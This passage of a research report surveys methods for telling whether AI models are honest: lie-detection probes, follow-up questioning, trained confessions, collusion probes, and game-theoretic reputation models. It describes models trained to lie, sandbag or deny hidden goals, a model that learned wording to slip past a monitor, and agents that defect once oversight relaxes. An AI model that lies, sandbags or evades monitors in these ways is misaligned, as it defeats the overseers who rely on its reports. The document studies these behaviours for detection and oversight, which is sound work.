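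Developers could also keep some data out of training. The forum post *some hacky elk ideas* suggests that this would work best with an entire type of data that would take separate effort to fake. For instance, developers could hold back the readings of a scale under the pedestal and later compare them with the reporter's answers. If the reporter says that the diamond is there but the scale shows no weight, something is wrong. But a thief who knows about the scale can leave a stone of the same weight so that the readings don't change. The post also points out that the predictor may have learned to recognize signs of coming tampering that people don't know about.

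The questioner could also open the vault after a plan has run. If she does this for enough plans, chosen at random from all those the system carries out, and the reporter was right every time, she can put a low upper bound on how often it is wrong, as the farmer did with her random queries. The theorem doesn't rule out this test, because she samples the situations that matter, including the complicated plans, and learns the truth about each from something other than the video. The test covers only what her inspection can detect. If she can't tell a diamond from a good glass copy, a reporter that predicts the outcome of her inspection will pass whether or not its answers are honest.

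She can also reward the reporter for answers that turn out to be correct, much as some auctions make it profitable for bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that such an auction works because the seller hands over the object. They want a system that answers honestly even when no reward depends on its answer. A questioner may have to decide before anyone can open the vault, or ask about a plan that would do irreversible harm if it went wrong. She then needs reason to think the reporter will be as accurate there as it was in the cases she inspected.

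## Language models questioned about what they believe

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Researchers can tell it to lie about the capital of Spain, ask again in a fresh conversation without that instruction, and know which answer was the lie. The farmer can't do this with the miller. Since 2023, researchers have used pairs of answers like this to test whether lies show up in a model's internal activity, in its answers to other questions, or in its own account of what it did.

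### When the answer and the internals disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, questions with two possible answers, and took the option to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. They also trained a probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ of science exam questions, and CREAK of factual claims written by crowd workers. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

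| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, answers | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

The probe did better in all six comparisons. Some researchers had taken similar results to mean that models encode the truth but output something else. Liu and colleagues examined the confidence of the model's and the probe's answers where the two differed, and sorted these disagreements into three kinds.

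- In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In *deception*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep this word from earlier work and don't claim that the model intends anything.
- In *heterogeneity*, the model and the probe each do better on a different group of questions.

Only CREAK produced many disagreements of the deception kind. The models' own answers on CREAK were barely more accurate than chance, and Liu and colleagues used a single question format, which they suspect was a poor one. The models may just have failed to work out the task from that format.

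Much of the probes' advantage came from better *calibration*, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. GPT-J's probe was well calibrated on all three sets, while the model's own answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Averaging the two also helped. On SciQ, a weighted average was right 90.5% of the time, more often than either alone. The answers therefore added information that the probe lacked, which they would not have done if the probe had simply read a truth that the answers concealed.

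The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but were 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. So when a probe contradicts a model's answer, there is some reason to suspect a representational gap if both the probe and the model are confident, and very little if either is unsure.

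### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

A questioner without access to a model's internals can still ask it more questions. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that these questions can be unrelated to the suspected lie. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions: 24 about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 with no clear answer ("Please pick randomly between yes and no. Which do you choose?"). They asked each question separately, returning each time to the point in the conversation just after the suspected lie, so that no answer could influence another. A simple statistical classifier then estimated from the pattern of answers whether the earlier statement was a lie.

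To identify lies, they used questions that the model answered correctly when not told to lie, and counted a wrong answer to any of these as a lie. They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5, using lies they had instructed the model to tell, and then tested the classifier on other lies and other models.

They measured its success by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every lie above every honest statement gets 1.

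| What the classifier had not seen in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 lying about new subjects | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 lying about one chosen topic only | 0.98 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
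| GPT-3.5 playing roles with a motive to lie | 0.76 |
| Models agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it had just lied was useless, because it never admitted to it. Questions without a clear answer worked surprisingly well if the classifier used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", not just the word it chose. With these questions alone, the classifier scored 0.99 on lies about one topic and 0.81 on the role-played lies. Using probabilities with the full set of questions also raised the worst result in the table from 0.42 to 0.74. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't understand why the method carries over from one model to another.

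Pacchiardi and colleagues had found what this report calls exploitable structure. Lying changed how the models answered afterwards, so a few dozen answers to unrelated questions gave evidence about whether an earlier statement was a lie. But the classifier seems to track whether a model is going to lie next. The correlation between its score and the rate of later lies was between 0.84 and 0.96. It raised false alarms when a model had been told to lie but had not yet lied, and it missed lies when the model had since been told to be truthful. (They also report that it predicted which of two near-identical instructions would stop the lying, but the percentages they print show the opposite, perhaps because of a swapped label.) A model that tells a single lie and otherwise behaves as usual might not show this pattern.

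### Lies that come from training

Researchers find it convenient to tell a model to lie, but they worry most about lies that a model has learned in training and tells without being told to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the two kinds and tested four detectors.

- A *judge*, which is another language model (GPT-5.5 Pro), reads the whole exchange, including the reasoning text that the model wrote before answering, and grades its own confidence that the model lied.
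- The *unrelated-questions* classifier follows Pacchiardi and colleagues, with 50 questions and probabilities.
- The *Apollo probe*, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads the model's internal activity while it gives its answer.
- The *did-you-lie probe* is new. The questioner asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the internal activity at the moment of the "yes" or "no", so it can contradict the answer.

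To test detectors on instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. All four detectors did better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those models could have been harder to read.

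To study trained lies, researchers built 13 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied. One acts as if the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then does so. Other organisms invent academic citations or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions written in English. Median balanced accuracy was as follows:

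| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only exchanges in which the reasoning text showed the hidden belief, in effect selecting lies that a reader of that text could catch. On Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, the judge scored only 0.53 even on instructed lies.

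Some of the loss comes from the alarm threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary harmless answers. The Apollo probe's AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, so it tended to score lies above honest answers, but few lies reached the threshold. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught about 5% of the lies.

The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, so they had trouble with this type of lie even without the training. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that the training caused its later drop.

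All 13 organisms derive from two closely related models, and their training imitates an instruction to lie, so lies that arise in other ways may be easier or harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but that none yet supports a confident claim about what a model believes.

### What an unreliable detector does to the number of queries

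The farmer's 2,995 random queries were enough to rule out a gap rate of 1 in 1,000 because she recognised every gap she met. A lie detector, however, can miss lies and flag honest answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold for flagging a lie using the scores of single words pooled across texts, when the method called for each text's average score. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

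If a questioner using a detector with these rates can investigate every alarm by some other means, the loss is moderate. The probability that a model with a gap rate of 1 in 1,000 goes undetected through n random queries is now (1 − 0.001 × 0.732)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 4,092 queries. She will have to investigate around 40 false alarms during those queries.

If she has only the detector, she must count alarms. A model with no gaps sets off alarms on 1% of queries, and a model with a gap rate of 1 in 1,000 sets them off on

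0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 73.2% ≈ 1.07%.

She needs roughly 213,000 queries to tell these two rates apart with 95% reliability in each direction. She also has to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly, because a detector that wrongly flags 1.1% of honest answers would make a perfectly honest model look worse than the dishonest one. More queries won't reveal the model's lies if they are a kind the detector can't detect, as most of the trained lies were for the Apollo probe.

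### Asking a model to report on itself

OpenAI has tried training a model to answer the direct question better. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to produce a *confession*, a second output that reports on its first. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, a separate message prompts the model to report how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. The confession is rewarded only for honesty. The model keeps its reward for the original answer even if it cheated to get it, so it loses nothing by admitting it. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where informants can turn themselves in and still keep the proceeds.

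Joglekar and colleagues tested the model on situations unlike those in training, including ones where it could deceive or exploit flaws in how a task was scored. When it lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often confessed honestly, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions. This suggests much of the honesty was there before the training. The method also needs someone to judge which confessions are honest, so a model might learn, like the simulator in the vault example, to confess only what the judge would recognise as misconduct.

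*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two related methods. Self-report fine-tuning trains models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions, and models trained this way also admitted hidden aims in adversarial tests. Split personality training instead trains a removable add-on to report honestly. The add-on is switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training it can't change how the model behaves.

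All of this assumes that the model has an accurate account to give. The miller in the first section who says "I always pay" was sincere but wrong, and language models can be wrong about themselves in the same way. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which has no known hidden aim. It falsely confessed on four, including one that asked whether it had a hidden objective, yet it answered no when asked whether it had a *secret* objective. They put the same questions to a version trained to exploit biases in how AI systems are scored. That version denied most of the true descriptions of its aim and falsely claimed a secret objective to take over the world. Its denials could be lies or ignorance, and the answers alone don't show which.

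In another test, a model trained to underperform on certain evaluations correctly admitted to doing so on one set of mathematics problems. It also made seven false confessions, including that it had been trained to attack humanity. Because the model admitted to nearly everything, its correct admission is very weak evidence that it underperformed.

Newer models made far fewer false confessions. On 160 questions about four odd behaviours that none of the models had, Llama 3.3 70B confessed 31 times, while one recent Qwen model confessed once and another four times. But the right answer to every question was "no", so a model that always denies misconduct would have scored perfectly without any insight into itself. Experiments that link a model's reports to known facts about its internals provide better evidence. *Split Personality Training* cites Binder and colleagues (2024) and Anthropic (2025)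 as showing that models have some privileged access to facts about themselves, with causal evidence connecting their reports to their internal states. A questioner would still need to know which questions this access covers, and the failures of Llama 3.3 70B suggest that she can't assume it covers a model's aims.

### Do the tests contain any deception?

A deception detector's score depends on how testers label their examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an example as strategic, testers have to know what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

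A dog whines at the door and then plays in the garden, leaving its owner with the false belief that it needed the toilet. The dog may understand that whining creates this belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One could find out by checking whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to a user called Alice may be responding to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

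Smith and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The output doesn't show whether the model planned this or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people without representing the monitor at all.

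Language models are usually reluctant to deceive, so experimenters often give them a part to play. Several of the lies in Pacchiardi and colleagues' harder tests came from a model cast as a salesperson or a frightened witness. It is unclear whether a model playing a dishonest salesperson is trying to mislead anybody, since an actor who plays a murderer doesn't want anyone dead. A prompt can also change what a model believes, and a model that contradicts its other answers for this reason is being honest both times.

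Cooney and colleagues avoid the question of intent by testing only for lying, defined as stating what one believes to be false, but belief is hard to establish too. They surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They also checked a data set in which models under pressure appear to give wrong answers to dangerous science questions on purpose. In 34% of the examples labelled as lies, their checking model's answer differed from the supposedly correct one, so some of the answers labelled as lies may have been right.

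They also acknowledge a circularity in their remedy. To prove that a model is lying, testers need a method for finding out what it believes, and any such method is itself a lie detector. Tests can therefore include only lies that someone already knows how to catch.

The objection is strongest when someone offers a high score as proof that a detector would catch a scheming system. It is weaker for someone deciding how far to rely on a model in ordinary use, since a false answer that comes from habit can harm her as much as a calculated one. Smith and colleagues reply that habits like flattery show up in ordinary behavioural tests, so developers can measure and correct them without a deception detector. Such tests can miss strategic deception because the system may behave well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. They accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic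 ones, but checking this requires examples of strategic deception.

### The case for looking inside

Despite these problems, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI deception team, 2026) argues for methods that read a model's internals. A model could learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex, but one that lies only when nobody can catch it, and invents plausible excuses, probably has to track both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. If so, its internals contain something a probe could detect. Using a probe also doesn't require a second model that is both trustworthy and clever enough to detect the first one's deception. Because a probe can be a simple classifier, it has no aims that could lead it to side with the model it is checking.

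To show why outputs may not be enough, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having any such goal unless the questioner gives a password. Another model interrogated it and got only convincing denials. The example shows that questioning can fail when a model has been trained to deny its goal, but not that a probe would have succeeded. Smith and colleagues could also fairly ask whether this model conceals anything or has just learned two habits.

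The team acknowledge that a simple probe can find only information that the network stores in a simple form, and that it may pick up the wrong property. A probe also relies only on its training examples, whereas a language model used as a judge can apply broad knowledge to a new situation. They see the main open question as whether probes work in situations unlike their training examples. Cooney and colleagues' results support this concern, since probes trained on lies that models were instructed to tell did badly on lies that models had been trained to tell.

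### Probes for collusion

Tests with several AI agents show that a probe's score can be very misleading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for telling deceptive from honest responses by a model with 70 billion parameters. In a small, similar experiment in 2026, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, 200 prompts, half of which told it to collude with other members of a committee. They trained probes at nine layers of the network to tell the two halves apart. AUROC was 0.60 to 0.66 when the training and test prompts came from the same scenarios. On scenarios left out of training, it was 0.55 to 0.60 at seven layers and slightly higher at the other two.

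The two tests differ in much more than model size, so their results don't show that small models hide collusion better than large ones hide lies.

- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe looked for deception in a single model's responses. The smaller experiment looked for an instruction to collude, whether or not the model acted on it.
- The smaller experiment had only 200 examples, and each unseen scenario contained four of them, so its results varied enormously from one scenario to the next.
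- A simple classifier that looked only at the words of the prompts separated the two halves clearly. The information was there for the model to read, and the probes failed to recover it in a general form.

Larger models give very different results on the same committee scenarios, which come from NARCBench, a set of tests by Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They trained probes on committee discussions in four open models and tested the probes on a blackjack game in which players secretly signalled to each other. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while language models that read only the transcript could not identify the colluders without examples. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion had arisen without anyone asking for it. In one such setting, the agents put their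 coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes, so the transcripts would have given a reader almost no evidence of collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a flaw in the tests that produced the near-perfect scores. Every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction without detecting what the agent had decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published probe distinguished these refusers from colluders no better than chance (AUROC 0.46). Another published method flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

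Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined, and the probe relied mostly on that sentence. Removing both the instruction and the extra sentence from the text the model processed lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.61. Scoring discussions after the final vote also inflated results. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

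They also found evidence that a probe can detect the decision to collude. They gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a threshold that flagged 1% of episodes without collusion, it caught 45% of attempts, too few to rely on. A monitor that read only the public discussion would have done far worse, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Even a reader that knew every agent's public position caught only 5%. FAR.AI's argument that outputs can lack the evidence is sound in this case, although the probes are much weaker than their first scores suggested.

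Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to have the aim of colluding, without giving them any instruction. Probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' best probes on trained lies. Mohsin and Rahman point out that the high score may partly reflect some other effect of the training, so they draw conclusions about decisions only where several different comparisons agree.

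### Strong patterns and weak ones

The most visible pattern in a network's activity need not be the one that matters most for its behaviour, as when a probe detects the instruction instead of the decision. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small network whose task the experimenters controlled completely.

The network learned to answer two separate questions about a string of ones and zeros, and it answered both without error on new strings. The answer to the easy question depended on the input in a simple, additive way, while the answer to the hard one depended on how several digits combined. At the last stage before its output, the network used its internal activity in the same way for both questions. Yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in that activity, and the hard one for about 5%.

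Someone looking for the network's main patterns would have found the easy feature but might have missed the hard one. Comparisons between networks are misleading in the same way. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained only on hard questions could look less like each other than like networks that performed an easier task.

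Networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more room in their representations, which partly explains the difference. When the experimenters taught the hard feature first, the difference shrank. Networks can also store the same hard feature in different ways. Suppose an answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. One network might detect "first on, second off" and "second on, first off", while another detects "at least one on" and "both on". Both networks give the same answers, but a probe fitted to one would not work on the other.

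Probes can still be useful. The small network's own output stage could read the hard feature, so a probe trained with enough correct labels could read it too. A probe is most likely to read the wrong feature when its labels fit an easy feature as well as the one the questioner cares about. In the collusion tests, the easy feature may well have been whether an agent had received an instruction, and the hard feature may well have been whether it had decided to act on it.

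Lampinen and colleagues give encrypted computation as an extreme case. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer carries out an ordinary calculation and gets the right result, but every intermediate value looks random to anyone without the key. Nobody suggests that language models work like this. The example shows that someone could observe all of a system's internal activity and still be unable to tell what it is computing.

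A probe can therefore fail to detect a property that the model uses, as Liu and colleagues also note, or detect one that the model doesn't use. Researchers usually address this by intervening on the model. If they change the activity that a probe reads as "the diamond is gone", and the model then acts as though the diamond were gone, they have reason to think that this activity helps to drive its behaviour, though only in the situations they tested.

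## An agent with a good track record

The farmer cannot read the miller's internals, but she can find out what he has done. An agent's *track record* is its observed past behaviour, in situations that the questioner may not have chosen. The miller's track record looks excellent. He has bought on credit every week for nineteen years and kept all of his thousand or so promises to pay, and he says he will always keep them.

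Suppose he cares only about money. While his suppliers trust him, their credit earns him 5 coins a week, and he values each week's coins at 0.9 of the previous week's. If he cheats one supplier, they all stop selling to him for good. The trade he would lose is worth

5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 45

coins to him today, so he breaks a promise only when that brings him more than 45. (The sum leaves out any profit from cheating later, which would give him more reason to wait.)

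Now suppose that breaking a promise would never have brought him more than 40 coins. This miller and an honest one were both certain to keep all thousand promises, so the record fits both equally well, just as the labels in the vault example fitted both reporters. The farmer can safely predict that he will pay next week if the temptation is 40 coins or less, but she has learned nothing about whether he would resist 60.

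She would learn more from a single promise that he kept when breaking it would have earned him 60 coins. It would rule out this particular selfish miller, though not a more patient one. If he values each week's coins at a fraction d of the previous week's, his future trade is worth 5d/(1 − d), which is 95 coins when d is 0.95 and 495 when d is 0.99. Resisting 60 coins rules out only selfish millers with d below about 0.92. The largest temptation resisted in a track record therefore matters more than the number of promises kept.

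Behaviour near the end of a relationship is informative for the same reason. If the miller secretly plans to leave the valley in ten weeks, his remaining honest trade is worth about 29 coins, and in his last week it is worth nothing. If he still pays his last debt, he has some motive other than future trade.

Evidence like this is hard to get. To stage a temptation of 60 coins, the farmer has to risk 60 coins, and she rarely knows which trade he expects to be his last. A random sample of his trades will include large temptations only as often as they occur. Guilt might keep him honest when 60 coins are at stake, but she can judge that only imperfectly from his face.

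### Why selfish agents build good records

Economists have studied when a selfish agent will behave like an honest one. They usually start from Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A shop has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. Starting a price war costs the shop more than sharing the town. In the last town the shop has no later rival to deter, so it shares. The rival in the nineteenth town can therefore work out that a price war there would deter nobody. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so the shop never fights and every rival opens.

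Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, noted that people commonly expect players to build reputations early in such games, although Selten's analysis rules this out. They added a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If rivals think there is even a slight chance that the shop enjoys fighting, an ordinary shop has a reason to fight early, because sharing once would show that it is ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result.

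The same argument applies to keeping promises. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) reports a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine about a patient player who meets a series of one-time partners, who can each see all earlier play. If the partners think he might be committed to a fixed way of acting, his equilibrium payoff can't fall below a certain level, because he could always imitate a committed player.

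A version of the miller example shows why imitation works. Suppose the farmers think there is a 1% chance that he is the kind of man who always pays. A few sell to him on credit regardless, and the others watch. As in the first section, a watcher will sell only if she thinks the chance of payment is above 4/7.

1. A man who always pays is certain to pay this week. By Bayes's rule, when the miller pays, the probability that he is such a man becomes its old value divided by the chance of payment.
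2. In any week when the watchers refuse to sell, they put the chance of payment at 4/7 or less. If he then pays, the probability rises by a factor of at least 7/4.
3. Starting from 1%, eight such increases bring it to at least 88%. A ninth would take it above 100%, which is impossible.

So if the miller always pays, the watchers refuse him credit in at most eight weeks in total. If he is patient, he will gladly accept that in exchange for years of credit.

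By the end, the watchers are confident that he will pay, but they may still doubt his honesty. If they realise that a selfish miller would pay too, his payments don't change the 1%. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012) describes a selfish player who "masks" as a committed one until observers are nearly certain that he is committed. They can become that certain only if they expected a selfish player to cheat more often than this one did.

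A selfish agent can pass off some cheating as accidents. If payments sometimes go astray on the road, the miller can occasionally keep the coins and blame the carrier. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* reports a result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson that this occasional cheating almost surely reveals the agent's nature in the long run, and *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) likewise notes that reputation effects don't last when observers see actions imperfectly. But detection can take years. If 5% of an honest miller's payments go astray and cheating raises this to 10%, the farmers need about 290 payments, or more than five years of weekly trade, to tell the two rates apart with 95% reliability in each direction.

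*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that, in a certain class of games, a patient player can earn at least what a committed player would, however short his partners' memories are. Once he has cheated while his reputation was good, he never gains by rebuilding it, even though his partners would eventually forget the cheating. A partner in these games who sees a good reputation can therefore infer that the player has not yet cheated while holding one, though he may still do so later.

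### How far past behaviour limits future behaviour

Bellot and colleagues ask how much an agent's behaviour in familiar situations reveals about what it will do in new ones. They make three assumptions.

- The agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, meaning a set of rules for how some things affect others, and takes the action that the model rates highest. It need not contain anything that looks like a model inside.
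- In the familiar situation, the model correctly predicts the results of each action.
- Observers know what the agent is trying to maximise and can see its actions and their results.

The first section introduced the example of a medical AI system that must treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Of 100 such patients, forty would have had that blood pressure anyway, so the second drug makes no difference to them, and the observers know how they respond to each treatment. The observers are uncertain about the other sixty, because nobody has seen how such people respond to treatment once their blood pressure has been changed.

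| Patients who recover | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 40 whose blood pressure stays the same | 20 | 40 |
| Of the 60 whose blood pressure changes | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Of all 100 | 20 to 80 | 40 to 100 |

Depending on its model, the system may therefore expect the second treatment to do anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than the first to 80 points better. The observers could rule out the first treatment only if the second were better even in the worst case. With the same recovery rates, this would happen if more than two thirds of ordinary patients already had the new blood pressure.

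Observers may be able to narrow the range if they have seen the system work in several different settings or know something about the causes involved. For example, if blood pressure were the only difference between the forty patients and the sixty, all the new patients would respond like the forty. The first treatment would then succeed half the time and the second every time, so the observers could predict the system's choice.

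Weaker assumptions widen the range. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much worse the system might consider the second treatment in several cases.

| What the observers know | Worst case for the second treatment |
|---|---|
| The three assumptions hold exactly | 40 points worse |
| The system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | 55 points worse |
| The system has its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the real one shows a healthy patient | 64 points worse |
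| Something unknown has changed patients' blood pressure, but 90% now have the level in question | 55 points worse |
| Something unknown has changed patients' blood pressure, with no further information | 100 points worse |

In the last case, the system's past behaviour rules out nothing, however much of it the observers have seen.

Some claims about an agent's beliefs cannot be tested with any record of this kind. Suppose the system says that it treats a patient fairly, meaning that, according to its own model, she would have done equally well if she had belonged to another group. If patients like her score 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, the model might imply that belonging to the other group would have changed her score by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero and always has a width of 1. The record can therefore never show that the system believes its decision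 is unfair, or even that it believes the decision is close to fair.

The third assumption is the hardest for the farmer to accept, because she doesn't know what the miller is trying to maximise. Honest and selfish millers want different things, but they act differently only when the temptation exceeds 45 coins. Bellot and colleagues show that if observers know nothing about how an agent's real goal relates to the one they can measure, they can learn nothing from its behaviour about what it will choose in a new situation.

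### When it pays to check less

Checking takes time, so a questioner with a reliable partner will want to do less of it. Perret and colleagues study when this is worthwhile, using repeated games in which a player must give up some of her payoff to find out what her partner did. A player using their *trusting* strategy begins by checking every round and copying her partner's last move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by three, she cooperates and checks only one round in four on average. If she ever catches a defection, she goes back to checking every round for the rest of the game.

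Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round, and each check subtracts a quarter of a point from the player who makes it. Two cooperative players who check every round each finish with 37.5 points. Two trusting players each check about 15 times and finish with about 46.3. The cheat mentioned in the first section, who defects once his partner trusts him, defects for about four rounds before a check catches him. Even if each of those rounds earns him 2 points, the highest value in the model, he finishes with about 10. But if the trusting player checks only one round in 25, the cheat defects for about 21 rounds and can earn nearly 45 points.

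Perret and colleagues simulated populations in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more. Whether trust helped depended on the game.

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding the trusting strategy and the cheat who exploits it increased cooperation at every checking cost they tried. At the highest costs, though, players who always defect were the most common.
- In games where cooperating is the best response to a cooperative partner, trusting players were common but did not increase cooperation. Players who always cooperated did well there without paying for any checks.
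- When players sometimes defected by mistake, trust increased cooperation in all the games. A player who checks every round retaliates for every slip, her partner retaliates in turn, and cooperation can collapse. A trusting player often fails to notice the slip.

Checking one round in 25 instead of one in four increased cooperation in the milder games and reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

They compare the cheat to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. The comparison is reasonable, but their cheat faces the same temptation in every round, so he gains nothing by waiting for a larger one. Occasional checks keep losses small in their model because no single round matters much. Such checks give little protection against an agent that pays a thousand small debts and then defaults on one that covers the whole harvest. A questioner should therefore decide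 how much to check based on the size of the trade as well as the partner's record.

### AI agents that pay to check a partner

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust between language models in a similar way. Four agents have to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password, and each knows the puzzle for only one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents support an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

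- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
- submit a password. If it is right, all the surviving agents escape, and if it is wrong, the agent that submitted it dies.

If nobody submits a password, one agent dies at random. An agent that escapes scores the coins it has left.

The same model plays three of the agents. The fourth follows a script, so Chen can decide when it gives a wrong answer. Nobody tells the others about its mistakes, so they must infer them from conflicting answers or a failed password. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from one game to the next. The average numbers of checks per game were as follows.

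| Model | No memory | Scripted agent always right | Scripted agent wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a partner that was always right, the first four models made 58% to 85% fewer checks than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini made 41% fewer, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's number of checks barely changed.

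These figures count checks on the whole team, including the other copies of the model. The scripted agent received only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks without memory, and about 14% when it was always right. Checks on that agent therefore fell from roughly 0.20 to 0.06 per game, a small part of the total drop of 2.38. The result is better evidence that GPT-5.1 grew to trust the team than that it trusted one partner with a good record.

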